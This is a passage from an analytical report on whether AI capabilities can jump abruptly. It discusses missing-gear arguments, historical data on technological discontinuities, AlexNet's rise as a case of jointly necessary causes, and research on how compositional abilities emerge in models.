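Two versions of the case for abrupt AI progress differ over what the last factor is. In the "secret sauce" version, it is a major conceptual breakthrough. In the "missing gear" version, it is a small part that the rest of the machine happens to need. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page about the debate, finds support for both in Yudkowsky's writings. He has stressed deep insights into how minds work, but he has also said that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. He once suggested that a project might take a decisive lead over a rival only seven days behind, and the wiki page cites this as a sign that the last step could be small.

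In Rothman's model, a missing gear is a small component of a sufficient cause. Neither Rothman nor Mackie makes the size of an effect depend on the size of its last component, so on both accounts a minor change can have a large result. But the other components must already be in place, which is a strong requirement. Yudkowsky conceded that evolution could not literally have built human intelligence as a machine with one gear missing, because natural selection does not build a mechanism around a part that does not exist yet. Engineers can, so a missing gear may be more likely in AI than in the evolution of brains.

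Supporters of both versions often appeal to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar brains and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so they should obtain a weak form of general ability early and then improve it. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such changes must exist. He is right that they are possible, but we cannot tell how common they are, or whether developers will come across one suddenly, from a single case that people noticed because its result was spectacular.

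AI Impacts raises another objection to the secret sauce, at least if the sauce is a single simple algorithm. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so an idea's simplicity is not enough to predict a discontinuity. Whether a jump comes from a secret sauce or a missing gear affects how much warning evaluators would get. A laboratory would probably know that it had made a major breakthrough, and rivals might need a long time to copy it. A missing gear could be one of a hundred routine changes to a training run, and its discoverers might not recognise it until they tested the finished model.

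### Why anyone would build up a surplus

When a capability lacks one factor, supplying that factor will cause a large jump only if the other factors are already well ahead of what the capability needs. AI Impacts doubts that a large surplus of hardware would build up. If more hardware brought outsized gains, it would be strange for developers to leave such a cheap improvement until last. The exception is when more hardware suddenly becomes useful, for instance because of a new algorithm. Complements behave this way, since a developer without the right method cannot yet benefit from the unused compute.

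But someone has to pay for the surplus before it is useful for the new capability. Aircraft makers had reason to build faster planes even without the Atlantic record, because speed was valuable on shorter flights and in war. A large surplus is therefore most likely in a factor that is valuable for some other purpose.

One kind of surplus arises because searching for a good design seems to need more computation than training a system, and training seems to need more than running it. A developer who succeeds could therefore run a huge number of copies immediately. AI Impacts answers that these would replace many copies of a slightly worse program, as a new audio player replaces an old one on millions of computers. If so, plentiful hardware can only enlarge a jump that something else causes.

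The prospect of a large reward should also reduce surpluses, since it attracts people to the problem early. AI Impacts' argument about payoff thresholds rests on the same reasoning, and *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether that argument assumes people know where the threshold is. It has to assume this, because people won't spend heavily to reach a threshold they haven't noticed.

Grace's account of nuclear weapons shows why that matters. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes that people apparently understood that such weapons were possible only when it was already well worth developing them on a huge scale, so the payoff could not attract effort in earlier decades.

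A known payoff does not guarantee smooth progress either. The *Daily Mail* offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and many teams competed for it, but a flight that covered only most of the distance would not have won. This example does not refute AI Impacts' argument, which concerns value for money, because the winning plane was a converted bomber carrying two men and could not replace a passenger liner.

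Christiano applies the point about effort to AI. He attributes the leap made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to the arrival of a large laboratory in a field where one programmer might have written a leading program, and he thinks the leap was equal to only a few years of progress. An industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars should have fewer neglected opportunities. Yudkowsky answered that the money might go to the field as a whole while the decisive technique came from an obscure part of it. The history of Atlantic crossing speeds slightly supports Christiano. Progress was incremental when shipping companies competed for the speed record, but there were several jumps, each equal to about twenty years of progress, in the later era of flight, when the record seems to have mattered less. AI Impacts calls this weak support for the idea that jumps occur in neglected measures.

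Sometimes a surplus exists because nobody wants the result. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but had not been worth building, because it was inaccurate and served mainly to frighten Parisians. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* makes a similar point about tall buildings, saying that their heights have tracked the available technology very poorly. The commenter expects AI to track the available technology more closely, because the AI capabilities people worry about are much more valuable than height, but adds that penicillin was also valuable and went unused for about a decade.

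### Rival methods and broader measures

A new technology always makes infinite progress on some measure that was zero before it existed, as the first roller coaster did on people's enjoyment of roller coasters. AI Impacts thinks such leaps are seldom important, because people will already have been pursuing anything important by other means. If the first human-level AI had a new quality that could transform the economy, for example, it would also cause a jump in older measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Broad measures like that rarely jump, so AI Impacts doubts that the new quality would start at a high level.

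A broad measure can be less smooth than a narrow one. Grace observes that a jump or a sudden change of pace can occur when a smooth, narrow trend overtakes a broader one. With the flight of 1919, the speed of crossing the Atlantic by any means jumped when a narrower trend, the speed of planes, overtook it.

The size of a jump depends more on how good the existing alternative is than on how broad the measure is. When the first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858, it sent a message of 98 words in 16 hours, while the fastest ships took over a week. For a message of 140 characters, this was one of the largest discontinuities that Grace found. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would still have been faster. An AI model can likewise be a breakthrough for a user who has no other help and almost useless to an expert with a well-equipped laboratory. Evaluators measuring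 how much danger a model adds therefore have to specify whose abilities it adds to.

### How often large jumps happen

Grace and her colleagues looked for discontinuities in 38 trends. They found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities of at least 100 years of progress, five that caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years, and 48 that caused departures harder to distinguish from noise or an uncertain trend. Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year and accounted for about 14% of all progress.

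Large jumps take up very little time but account for a substantial share of progress. For a level of performance picked at random from the range covered by one of these trends, the chance that the trend reached it during a large jump is about 14% on average. For an evaluator worried about a particular danger threshold, the 14% is therefore more relevant than the 0.1%, which could make jumps seem negligible.

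Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary technology, since the researchers chose many of the trends because they suspected discontinuities in them. Grace therefore treats 32%, the proportion of trends with a large, robust discontinuity, as an upper bound at best. The discontinuities were also unevenly spread across the trends. Four of the ten events came from three measures of transatlantic speed. The sixteen trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any kind, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity.

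The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big".

| | Grace | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 38 trends, many of them suspected of jumping | 50 technologies from a general list |
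| Method | Measurements of past progress | Judgement after brief reading |
| Share with a large jump | 32% | 24%, or perhaps 8% by Grace's standard |
| Yearly rate | About 0.1% per trend | About 0.1% per technology |

The figure of 8% assumes that a third of Sempere's big discontinuities would pass Grace's stricter test. That is plausible, since AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. The matching yearly rates are less reassuring than they look, because Sempere's rate depends heavily on the date he starts counting from. He combined a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump with a rate of 1% a year if it does. He got the 1% by counting only the years since 1750 or since the technology began, whichever was later. When he counted from each technology's first appearance, the wait before a big jump averaged 1,055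 years.

Sempere guessed that AI has a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point and that, if one is going to happen, the chance is about 2% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.6% a year, which is six times his general rate. He admitted he had no principled method for making this adjustment.

Neither study gives the rate that AI evaluators most need, which is how often jumps equal to a few months of progress occur. We cannot infer that rate from a count of century-sized jumps, which are far larger. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, a century of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview would be 1,570 points, nearly ten times that model's total score. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps as an open question.

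Grace's results are more directly useful for predicting what follows a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees an AI measure jump should expect faster progress afterwards, rather than progress at the old rate from a higher level.

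### Whether more parts make progress smoother

Grace asks whether a trend becomes smoother when it depends on more parts. A car's top speed depends on more things than the energy density of its fuel, so we might expect it to jump less. But she also notes that eight trends in basic physics, which we might expect to have few parts, were not especially jumpy. The answer depends on whether the parts' effects add up or no part is useful until all are present, though this is an inference from the component-cause model, not a finding of Grace's.

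If the parts' contributions simply add up, and total ten units of performance, then with two equal parts, performance rises by five units when each one arrives. With ten equal parts, it rises in small steps of one unit, as long as the parts arrive at different times.

Now suppose that performance stays at zero until every part is present. As in the example of four missing factors, each part arrives independently at a rate of 0.1 a year. After arriving, it improves by one unit a year, and the weakest part limits the whole. Assume also that the last part arrives good enough not to be the limit. The weakest part is then the one that arrived just before the last, and the average gap between those two arrivals is ten years however many parts there are. The average jump is therefore always ten units:

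| Number of parts | Each step if parts add | Average jump if parts gate | Average wait for the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 units | 10 units | 15 years |
| 4 | 2.5 units | 10 units | 20.8 years |
| 10 | 1 unit | 10 units | 29.3 years |

More parts make progress smoother if their contributions add up, but only delay the jump if performance depends on the weakest part. If performance depended on the product of the parts instead, the older parts' longer head start would also count, and more parts would make the jump larger. The effect of having more parts therefore depends on how they combine, which may explain why the physics trends were not especially jumpy. Eight trends are too few to test that explanation.

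Most AI systems probably have both additive and conjunctive parts. Many small improvements to a training recipe add up fairly smoothly, but a task that takes fifty correct steps in a row will fail if the model can't do one of them. Averaging across tasks can hide the resulting jumps. Suppose an index averages 40 tasks, and a model's score on each goes straight from 0 to 100 when the last component it needs arrives. Each success raises the index by only 2.5 points, so the index looks smooth if the successes are spread out. If many of the tasks lack the same component, the index will also jump when that component arrives.

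## Deep learning's rise as a test case

In autumn 2012, AlexNet won an annual contest for labelling photographs, and within about two years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks of the same kind. AlexNet is a good test of conjunctive causation because its main ingredients appeared over 26 years, and other researchers had already tried several incomplete combinations of them.

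*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest, in which teams received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and then had to label new ones. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet won with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

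### Ingredients made for other purposes

Training a network with many layers requires knowing how each of its adjustable numbers affects the error. Backpropagation calculates this by working backwards from the output through the layers. The mathematics is older, but a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular. In 1989 LeCun's team used it to train a convolutional network (the one Karpathy later rebuilt), which searches for the same small patterns in every part of an image and so needs far fewer adjustable numbers. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's technology at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly.

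Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and video games created the market for them. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use its GPUs for other work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Few came at first, and downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group was an early user. It trained a speech recognition network on CUDA in 2009, and the quality of the results surprised Hinton.

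Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2007. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label millions of images. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. ImageNet got little attention when Li published it in 2009, so she started the contest the following year to interest more people.

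Two further ingredients came from Hinton's group. In 2010, Hinton and Vinod Nair described the rectified linear unit, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Networks learn faster with it than with the smoother formulas common until then. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, followed in July 2012, less than three months before the contest deadline. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) traces rectified units to 1969 and a version of dropout to 1990.

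Most of the surplus that AlexNet used had been created for other purposes. Gamers had paid for the GPUs, and people had put the photographs online to share them. ImageNet is a partial exception, since Li built it to advance object recognition, but she was hardly thinking about neural networks.

### What happened when a part was missing

This report infers how Mackie's and Rothman's definitions apply to AlexNet. If the effect is an error rate below 20% in the contest, the sufficient cause included a deep convolutional network with 60 million parameters, trained by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The cause also included units that learned quickly, measures to keep the network from memorising the photographs, enough computing power to go through them about 90 times in a reasonable time, and someone to try the combination.

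The other contestants' results are the best evidence that plentiful data and fast chips were not enough without a deep network. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, which learn to separate categories but had to work from visual features that people had designed by hand. These teams had the same kind of data as AlexNet, but their error rates did not fall below 25%. One of them, from the University of Amsterdam, trained a support vector machine on a GPU in 2011 for the related task of locating objects, and its error rate for labelling was 31.0%. The 2012 runner-up is an even closer comparison because it had the same photographs as AlexNet in the same year.

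LeCun's 1998 network shows what a convolutional network could do without AlexNet's computing power and data. It had seven layers to AlexNet's eight, but only 60,000 parameters to AlexNet's 60 million. Because LeCun lacked both computing power and data, the comparison cannot separate their effects. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size, and collecting enough labelled images would have been very expensive.

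Deep learning needed computing power, but that power did not have to come from GPUs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs. According to Understanding AI, this was hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, and even a hundredfold slowdown would have stretched six days to about 20 months. A rich enough laboratory could have used many ordinary processors at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that another team solved the same task a year later with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

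The nearest case of deep networks and GPUs without large amounts of labelled data is DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained on GPUs. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three standard collections of small images, including an error rate of 0.35% on handwritten digits. In August 2011 DanNet won a contest in recognising traffic signs. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), its error rate of 0.56% was half that of human volunteers and a sixth of the best non-neural method's. Deep networks and GPUs were therefore enough for narrow tasks without ImageNet, as they had been for speech in 2009, but large amounts of labelled data were a component cause of recognising a thousand kinds of object.

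A later experiment measured several of these factors separately. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, changed one thing at a time in a close relative of AlexNet that used smaller images. They counted only the network's first guess:

| Change | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| 800,000 training images instead of 1.2 million | 43.8% |
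| 400,000 training images | 39.3% |
| 200,000 training images | 30.5% |
| Network half as wide | 41.6% |
| Network a quarter as wide | 25.6% |
| An older formula (tanh) instead of rectified units | 40.1% |

Accuracy falls gradually as data and width shrink, with steeper losses at the low end, and never drops straight to zero. The causes are jointly necessary only when success means beating a rival method. On the 2010 test photographs, AlexNet's first guess was right 62.5% of the time, 8.2 points more than the 54.3% of the best earlier published method. If the losses in the table carried over to AlexNet, the older formula would have lowered its accuracy by 7.0 points, and a cut to 800,000 images would have lowered it by another 3.3. Either change alone would have left AlexNet ahead, but both together would have put it behind. This comparison is rough, partly because the older method would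 also have done worse with less data.

Longer training could have substituted for rectified units. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network reached a given training error six times as fast with rectified units as with an older formula. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training with the older formula would have taken about five weeks. That would have been possible for a single run, but they say they could not have experimented with such large networks at that speed. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that keeps a network's internal numbers in a convenient range, later made rectified units inessential. When Mishkin and colleagues tried another old formula, the sigmoid, their network did not learn at all. Adding batch normalisation raised the sigmoid version's score to 47.5%, slightly better than that of rectified units alone.

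Dropout is harder to judge. Without it, AlexNet overfitted substantially, but its developers give no error rate for that version. They also reduced overfitting by training on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048. Without these copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. Such precautions can partly replace one another, as in Karpathy's rerun. Nobody seems to have tested whether the best 2012 network without dropout would have kept its error rate below 20%.

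Other features of AlexNet were clearly unnecessary for this effect. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that using a second GPU lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the activity of neighbouring units lowered it by 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarised lowered it by 0.3. If those gains add, AlexNet without any of these features would have had an error rate of about 19%, still seven points better than the runner-up.

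### Three explanations of the turning point

Li's explanation is the closest to Rothman's model. She says that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" with AlexNet: neural networks, big data and GPU computing. A reader's comment on the Understanding AI article goes further, arguing that the conventional wisdom before 2012 was correct because the components did not work until somebody combined them. That is too strong, since LeCun's network had read cheques for years and DanNet had beaten people at recognizing traffic signs. The incomplete combinations worked on easier tasks, so they could have served as a warning.

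Schmidhuber puts the turning point in 2010 and 2011, when his group showed that plain backpropagation could train deep networks on GPUs. His group's DanNet won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012, the last one 20 days before the ImageNet deadline. It cut the error rate by 68% in traffic sign recognition, compared with AlexNet's 41% on ImageNet. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest. But the contest dates do not depend on his opinion, and Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and describe their own design as somewhat similar.

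Li and Schmidhuber are mostly explaining different effects. One is a deep network beating every other method in a vision contest, which had happened by 2011 and did not need ImageNet. The other is a deep network doing so on a thousand categories, which happened in 2012. Computer vision researchers changed their methods only after the 2012 result, although the earlier one had been public for more than a year by then.

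Hooker emphasises chance. Her term "hardware lottery" describes a research idea that wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than its rivals. Most of the algorithms behind deep learning had existed for decades, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that networks require. Most of the special machines that researchers built in the 1980s and 1990s were designed for logic-based AI, and the rest were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. The GPU, built for video games, then met the need by what Hooker calls a fluke. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also uses AlexNet as its example of hardware speeding up a line of research, and warns that specialised chips can hold back ideas that do not fit them.

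Hooker also makes an explicitly conjunctive claim, citing the "Anna Karenina principle", that a deficiency in any one of several factors makes a project fail. She says most breakthroughs in computer science follow it. Her emphasis on hardware explains the long delay before GPUs better than it explains what came after. Researchers trained networks on GPUs as early as 2004, eight years before AlexNet, and for much of that time there was no ImageNet. She concedes it is hard to know whether a given idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Without that knowledge, nobody can say how many other routes to the same ability existed in 2012, or whether one of them would have been better.

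### A small jump and a faster trend

For all its fame, AlexNet was a modest discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures it in three ways:

| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 years |

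AI Impacts prefers the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, because going from 50% errors to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. It also calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous, since the contest had run only twice.

The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011, so the early trend partly reflects a different test. Krizhevsky and colleagues give figures that avoid this problem. On the 2010 photographs, the best error rate was 28.2% in that year's contest and 25.7% in later published work, and AlexNet's was 17.0%. If 25.7% counts as the 2011 result, the three measures give discontinuities of about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years.

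AlexNet's lead is larger if the trend for non-neural methods is extended to 2012. Those methods did not improve on their 25.8% error rate that year, so their average gain over the two years was only 1.2 points a year. AlexNet was about 8 years ahead of this slower trend when measured by error rate, 10 years by the logarithm of the error rate, and 13 years by its inverse. So whether AlexNet passes AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off depends on whether one thinks the older methods were still improving in 2011 or had already stalled.

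On AI Impacts' figures, the plain error rate could not have shown a ten-year jump. A perfect program would have improved on the 2011 winner by 25.8 points, which is 10.75 years of progress, or 9.75 after subtracting the year that passed. A benchmark with a fast earlier trend and a fixed best score limits the size of any discontinuity, regardless of its cause. The other two measures have no such limit, but a ten-year jump would have required an error rate of about 10% using the logarithm of the error rate and 13% using its inverse.

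Deep learning also had to compete with support vector machines, which already labelled three in four photographs correctly. Completing the set of ingredients therefore could not make image recognition possible for the first time, whereas the first planes with enough range did that for non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

The later contests suggest that 2012 was mainly the start of faster progress. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning error rates:

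| Year | Winning error rate | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

A trained person misclassifies about 5% of the photographs. As a proportion of the remaining errors, AlexNet's improvement was typical of the next three years and four times that of the year before. The 2012 improvement stands out in percentage points because more errors were left to remove. The record fits Grace's tentative observation that a jump often coincides with a change in the growth rate. Someone who treated AlexNet as a one-off gain and expected the old improvement of 2.4 percentage points a year to resume would have predicted an error rate of about 9% in 2015.

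The change in methods was large because researchers choose between methods by comparing them with each other, not with the past trend. The five other teams in 2012 had error rates between 26.2% and 34.5%, so AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was larger than the gap between the runner-up and last place. AlexNet also looked likely to improve, as Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested better results would come simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Nobody could say the same with confidence about hand-designed features, which had just gone a year without progress. Switching was also easy, since the team published its code and the network had needed only two GPUs.

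In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Teams generally adopt a method fully or not at all, so a lead worth a few years of progress was enough to change nearly every team's choice.

### The view from December 2011

Suppose that somebody in December 2011 had tried to predict whether a neural network would soon win the ImageNet contest, by counting the factors in place. The public evidence was as follows:

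| Factor | Evidence by December 2011 | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| A deep network that people could train | Backpropagation, convolutional networks and DanNet | Yes |
| Enough labelled photographs | Two ImageNet contests | Yes, though nobody knew how many were enough |
| Affordable computing power | CUDA and DanNet's contest wins | Yes for small images, untested on ImageNet |
| Units that learn quickly | Rectified units, published in 2010 | Yes, but easy to overlook |
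| Protection against memorising | Altered copies of images | Partly, since dropout was unpublished |

A forecaster using the count would have thought a win was possible soon, though the contest's results so far made one look unlikely. Support vector machines had won both contests, the second winner had barely improved on the first, and Li was beginning to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms. But no team had yet entered a deep neural network, so those results were almost no evidence of how well one would do.

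The count would have been less useful for predicting the date. The GPU code, the photographs and the rectified units all existed by early 2011, so nearly as many factors were in place then as in December. If dropout was essential, the latest-arrival model fits well, because AlexNet followed dropout within three months. If a network without dropout could have won, the last missing factor was someone willing to try, and it took well over a year to arrive. Few people were working on the problem. Only four teams entered the 2011 contest, and neural networks were unpopular among vision researchers.

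It would also have given little idea of the size of the improvement. Extending the contest's trend would have given an error rate of about 23% for 2012. On traffic signs, DanNet had made a sixth as many errors as the best non-neural method, and applying that ratio to the 2011 ImageNet winner would have given 4%. That range covers everything from a minor improvement to better-than-human performance. The actual error rate was 16.4%.

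Someone making the same count for support vector machines would have found the data and GPUs equally available. A full list is therefore informative only if there is some reason to think the method benefits from the other factors. For deep learning, Hinton gave one such reason in 2009, when he presented his speech results at a conference and told about a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards. Cireşan and colleagues gave another in 2011 with DanNet, finding that deep networks did better than shallower ones.

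### The problem of hindsight

The table still relies on hindsight even though its evidence is restricted to 2011, because the choice of factors comes from knowing how AlexNet worked. A forecaster at the time might have listed different ones. According to Schmidhuber, many researchers before 2010 believed that a deep network needed an initial stage of learning from unlabelled data. A forecaster who still believed this in December 2011 would have added a factor that turned out to be unnecessary. Even Krizhevsky and colleagues expected this stage to help, and left it out only to simplify their experiments.

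The participants emphasised different factors. In their 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked rectified units as the most important of their network's new or unusual features. In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint, they called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In 2022 Hinton told VentureBeat that deep learning's success was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". These statements are compatible, but someone who had heard only one of them would have been watching only one factor.

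The number of factors also depends on how finely one divides them. Li counts three, but her dataset depended on Mechanical Turk, online photographs and an existing database of English nouns, each of which could be counted separately. A forecaster in 2004 could have listed "labelled data" as missing without foreseeing that a website for small paid tasks, which did not yet exist, would provide it. Dividing one factor into four can change the count from "two of three in place" to "two of six" without any change in the actual state of progress.

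Researchers' recollections of their own confidence are not much help either. Hinton told VentureBeat that he had always known the revolution was coming, and LeCun that he had had very little doubt. We have good reason to believe them, since both worked on neural networks through decades of unpopularity. But journalists interview the people whose ideas succeeded. Many researchers were presumably just as sure that logic-based AI, which dominated the field until the mid-1980s, would succeed, and they have had fewer chances to say so.

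Experiments like those of Mishkin and colleagues are less vulnerable to hindsight because they remove part of a network and measure the result instead of relying on memory. But they require a working network, so they could not have helped in 2011. They also show only what that design needed. Another design might have worked without the same part, as networks with sigmoid units did once batch normalisation was available.

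A fair test of counting factors would include cases in which the list looked complete but no breakthrough followed, and Hooker's history contains at least one. In the early 1990s researchers had backpropagation, convolutional networks and chips built for neural networks. Essays from the previous decade had argued that such networks needed hardware able to do many calculations in parallel, so an advocate could reasonably have counted every known factor as present or nearly so, yet the breakthrough was still about twenty years away. Many researchers concluded from the disappointing results that deep networks were too difficult to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that the networks needed far more labelled data and computing power.

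## Abilities that appear suddenly when their parts are learned

People combined inventions, chips and photographs to make AlexNet. A similar conjunction can arise inside a single model while it trains. Long addition, for example, is a composite capability with two component abilities, adding single digits and carrying. A model that has only one of these will get most long sums wrong. When a model learns the last component, the composite can appear quickly, even if the training has not changed.

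### Drawing a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this idea with image generators that drew a single shape, which could be a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. The researchers then asked for the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

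The generator got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth pass through the training images. Until about the tenth pass, it drew nearly everything in red, the more common colour in training. Around the 20th pass, it could draw in blue the unseen combinations closest to the training images. Around the 40th, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle.

Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each image, and Okawa and colleagues multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. If the probability of being right is 95% for shape, 95% for size and 10% for colour, the score is 9%, although the average is 67%. Multiplying therefore hid the early progress on shape and size. But it did not cause the score's late rise, because the curve for colour alone also stayed low until the final stage of training. Calling colour the missing factor is an inference from Rothman's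 model, though Okawa and colleagues do compare the requirement for all three to a logical AND.

They also offer a simple mathematical model. Suppose that a composite capability needs *n* components, and that at each training step the network has a probability *p* of learning any component it still lacks. If the components are independent and the network never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them by step *t* is a product, as it was for the four missing factors in the forecasting example:

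*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Training steps | One component | All eight components |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 63% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 87% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 95% |

Between steps 100 and 300, a single ability goes from 63% to 95%, while an eight-part ability goes from 2.6% to 67%. But the eight-part ability starts rising later and takes longer to rise. A single component goes from a 10% chance to a 90% chance in about 220 steps, starting at about step 10, while all eight together take about 290 steps, starting at about step 140. Charts of AI scaling usually give every tenfold increase the same width, which makes the eight-part ability look much steeper.

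*P* describes many training runs, or many composites of the same kind. In any single run, the composite is absent until the network learns the last component. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, although a version using photographs of faces partly reproduced the order in which the combinations appeared.

### Steady growth or a threshold

Theories of how models combine skills disagree about whether scaling should produce jumps. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) expect ability to grow steadily. They assume that each passage of text draws on a random set of skills, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and that answering questions about the passage requires all of them. Under the Chinchilla formula, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable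 part of the loss, and Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions fall in proportion.

Suppose that a model fails on 10% of passages. A pair of passages uses twice as many skills, and the model fails on at least one of the two no more than 20% of the time. If a model ten times larger fails on only 5% of passages, it fails on no more than 10% of pairs, so its failure rate on pairs is no higher than the smaller model's on single passages. By this reasoning, the larger model is at least as good with pairs of skills as the smaller one is with single skills. Each further tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills again, to four and then eight.

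These are lower bounds, so real progress could be faster. Training compute rises with the product of model size and data, so each doubling of the number of skills a model can combine takes about 100 times as much compute, and going from single skills to combinations of eight takes a million times as much. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term for most tasks. But 10,000 skills form more than 400 trillion sets of four, and no training text could include more than a small fraction of them, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of the sets must be combining skills in ways it did not see in training.

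In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) predict a threshold. They trained a small Transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which properties suit which things. In their example, men and lawyers can walk, and telephones can ring. If the training text mentions a man walking, a lawyer walking and a stoic man, a model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too, even if no sentence mentions a stoic lawyer.

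Percolation theory describes when such chains become common. In a graph of the training text, each thing and each property is a dot, and each pairing that appears in the text is a line. With few lines, the dots form small, separate clusters. One large cluster begins to form once the number of lines passes roughly the square root of the number of possible pairings. Its growth starts abruptly at this threshold, but its size increases continuously from almost nothing. With 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, there are 4 million possible pairings, so the threshold is about 2,000 lines. Below it, chains connect almost none of the pairs. The large cluster contains about 29% of the pairs at 3,000 lines and about 54% at 4,000, according to standard formulas for random graphs.

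In the experiment, the network learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its ability to unscramble sentences jumped shortly afterwards. It took much longer to learn which descriptions suit which things. Its accuracy on those eventually reached 30–35%, above the 20% maximum that memorised pairings could have accounted for.

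Lubana and colleagues then varied the number of properties. The point at which the network began to generalise about descriptions moved in proportion to the square root of that number, as percolation theory predicts, so quadrupling the number of properties doubled the wait. For unscrambling sentences that contained such descriptions, the wait grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the number made the wait eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this faster growth, so their theory predicts when the network learns which pairings are valid, but not when it can use that knowledge in a harder task.

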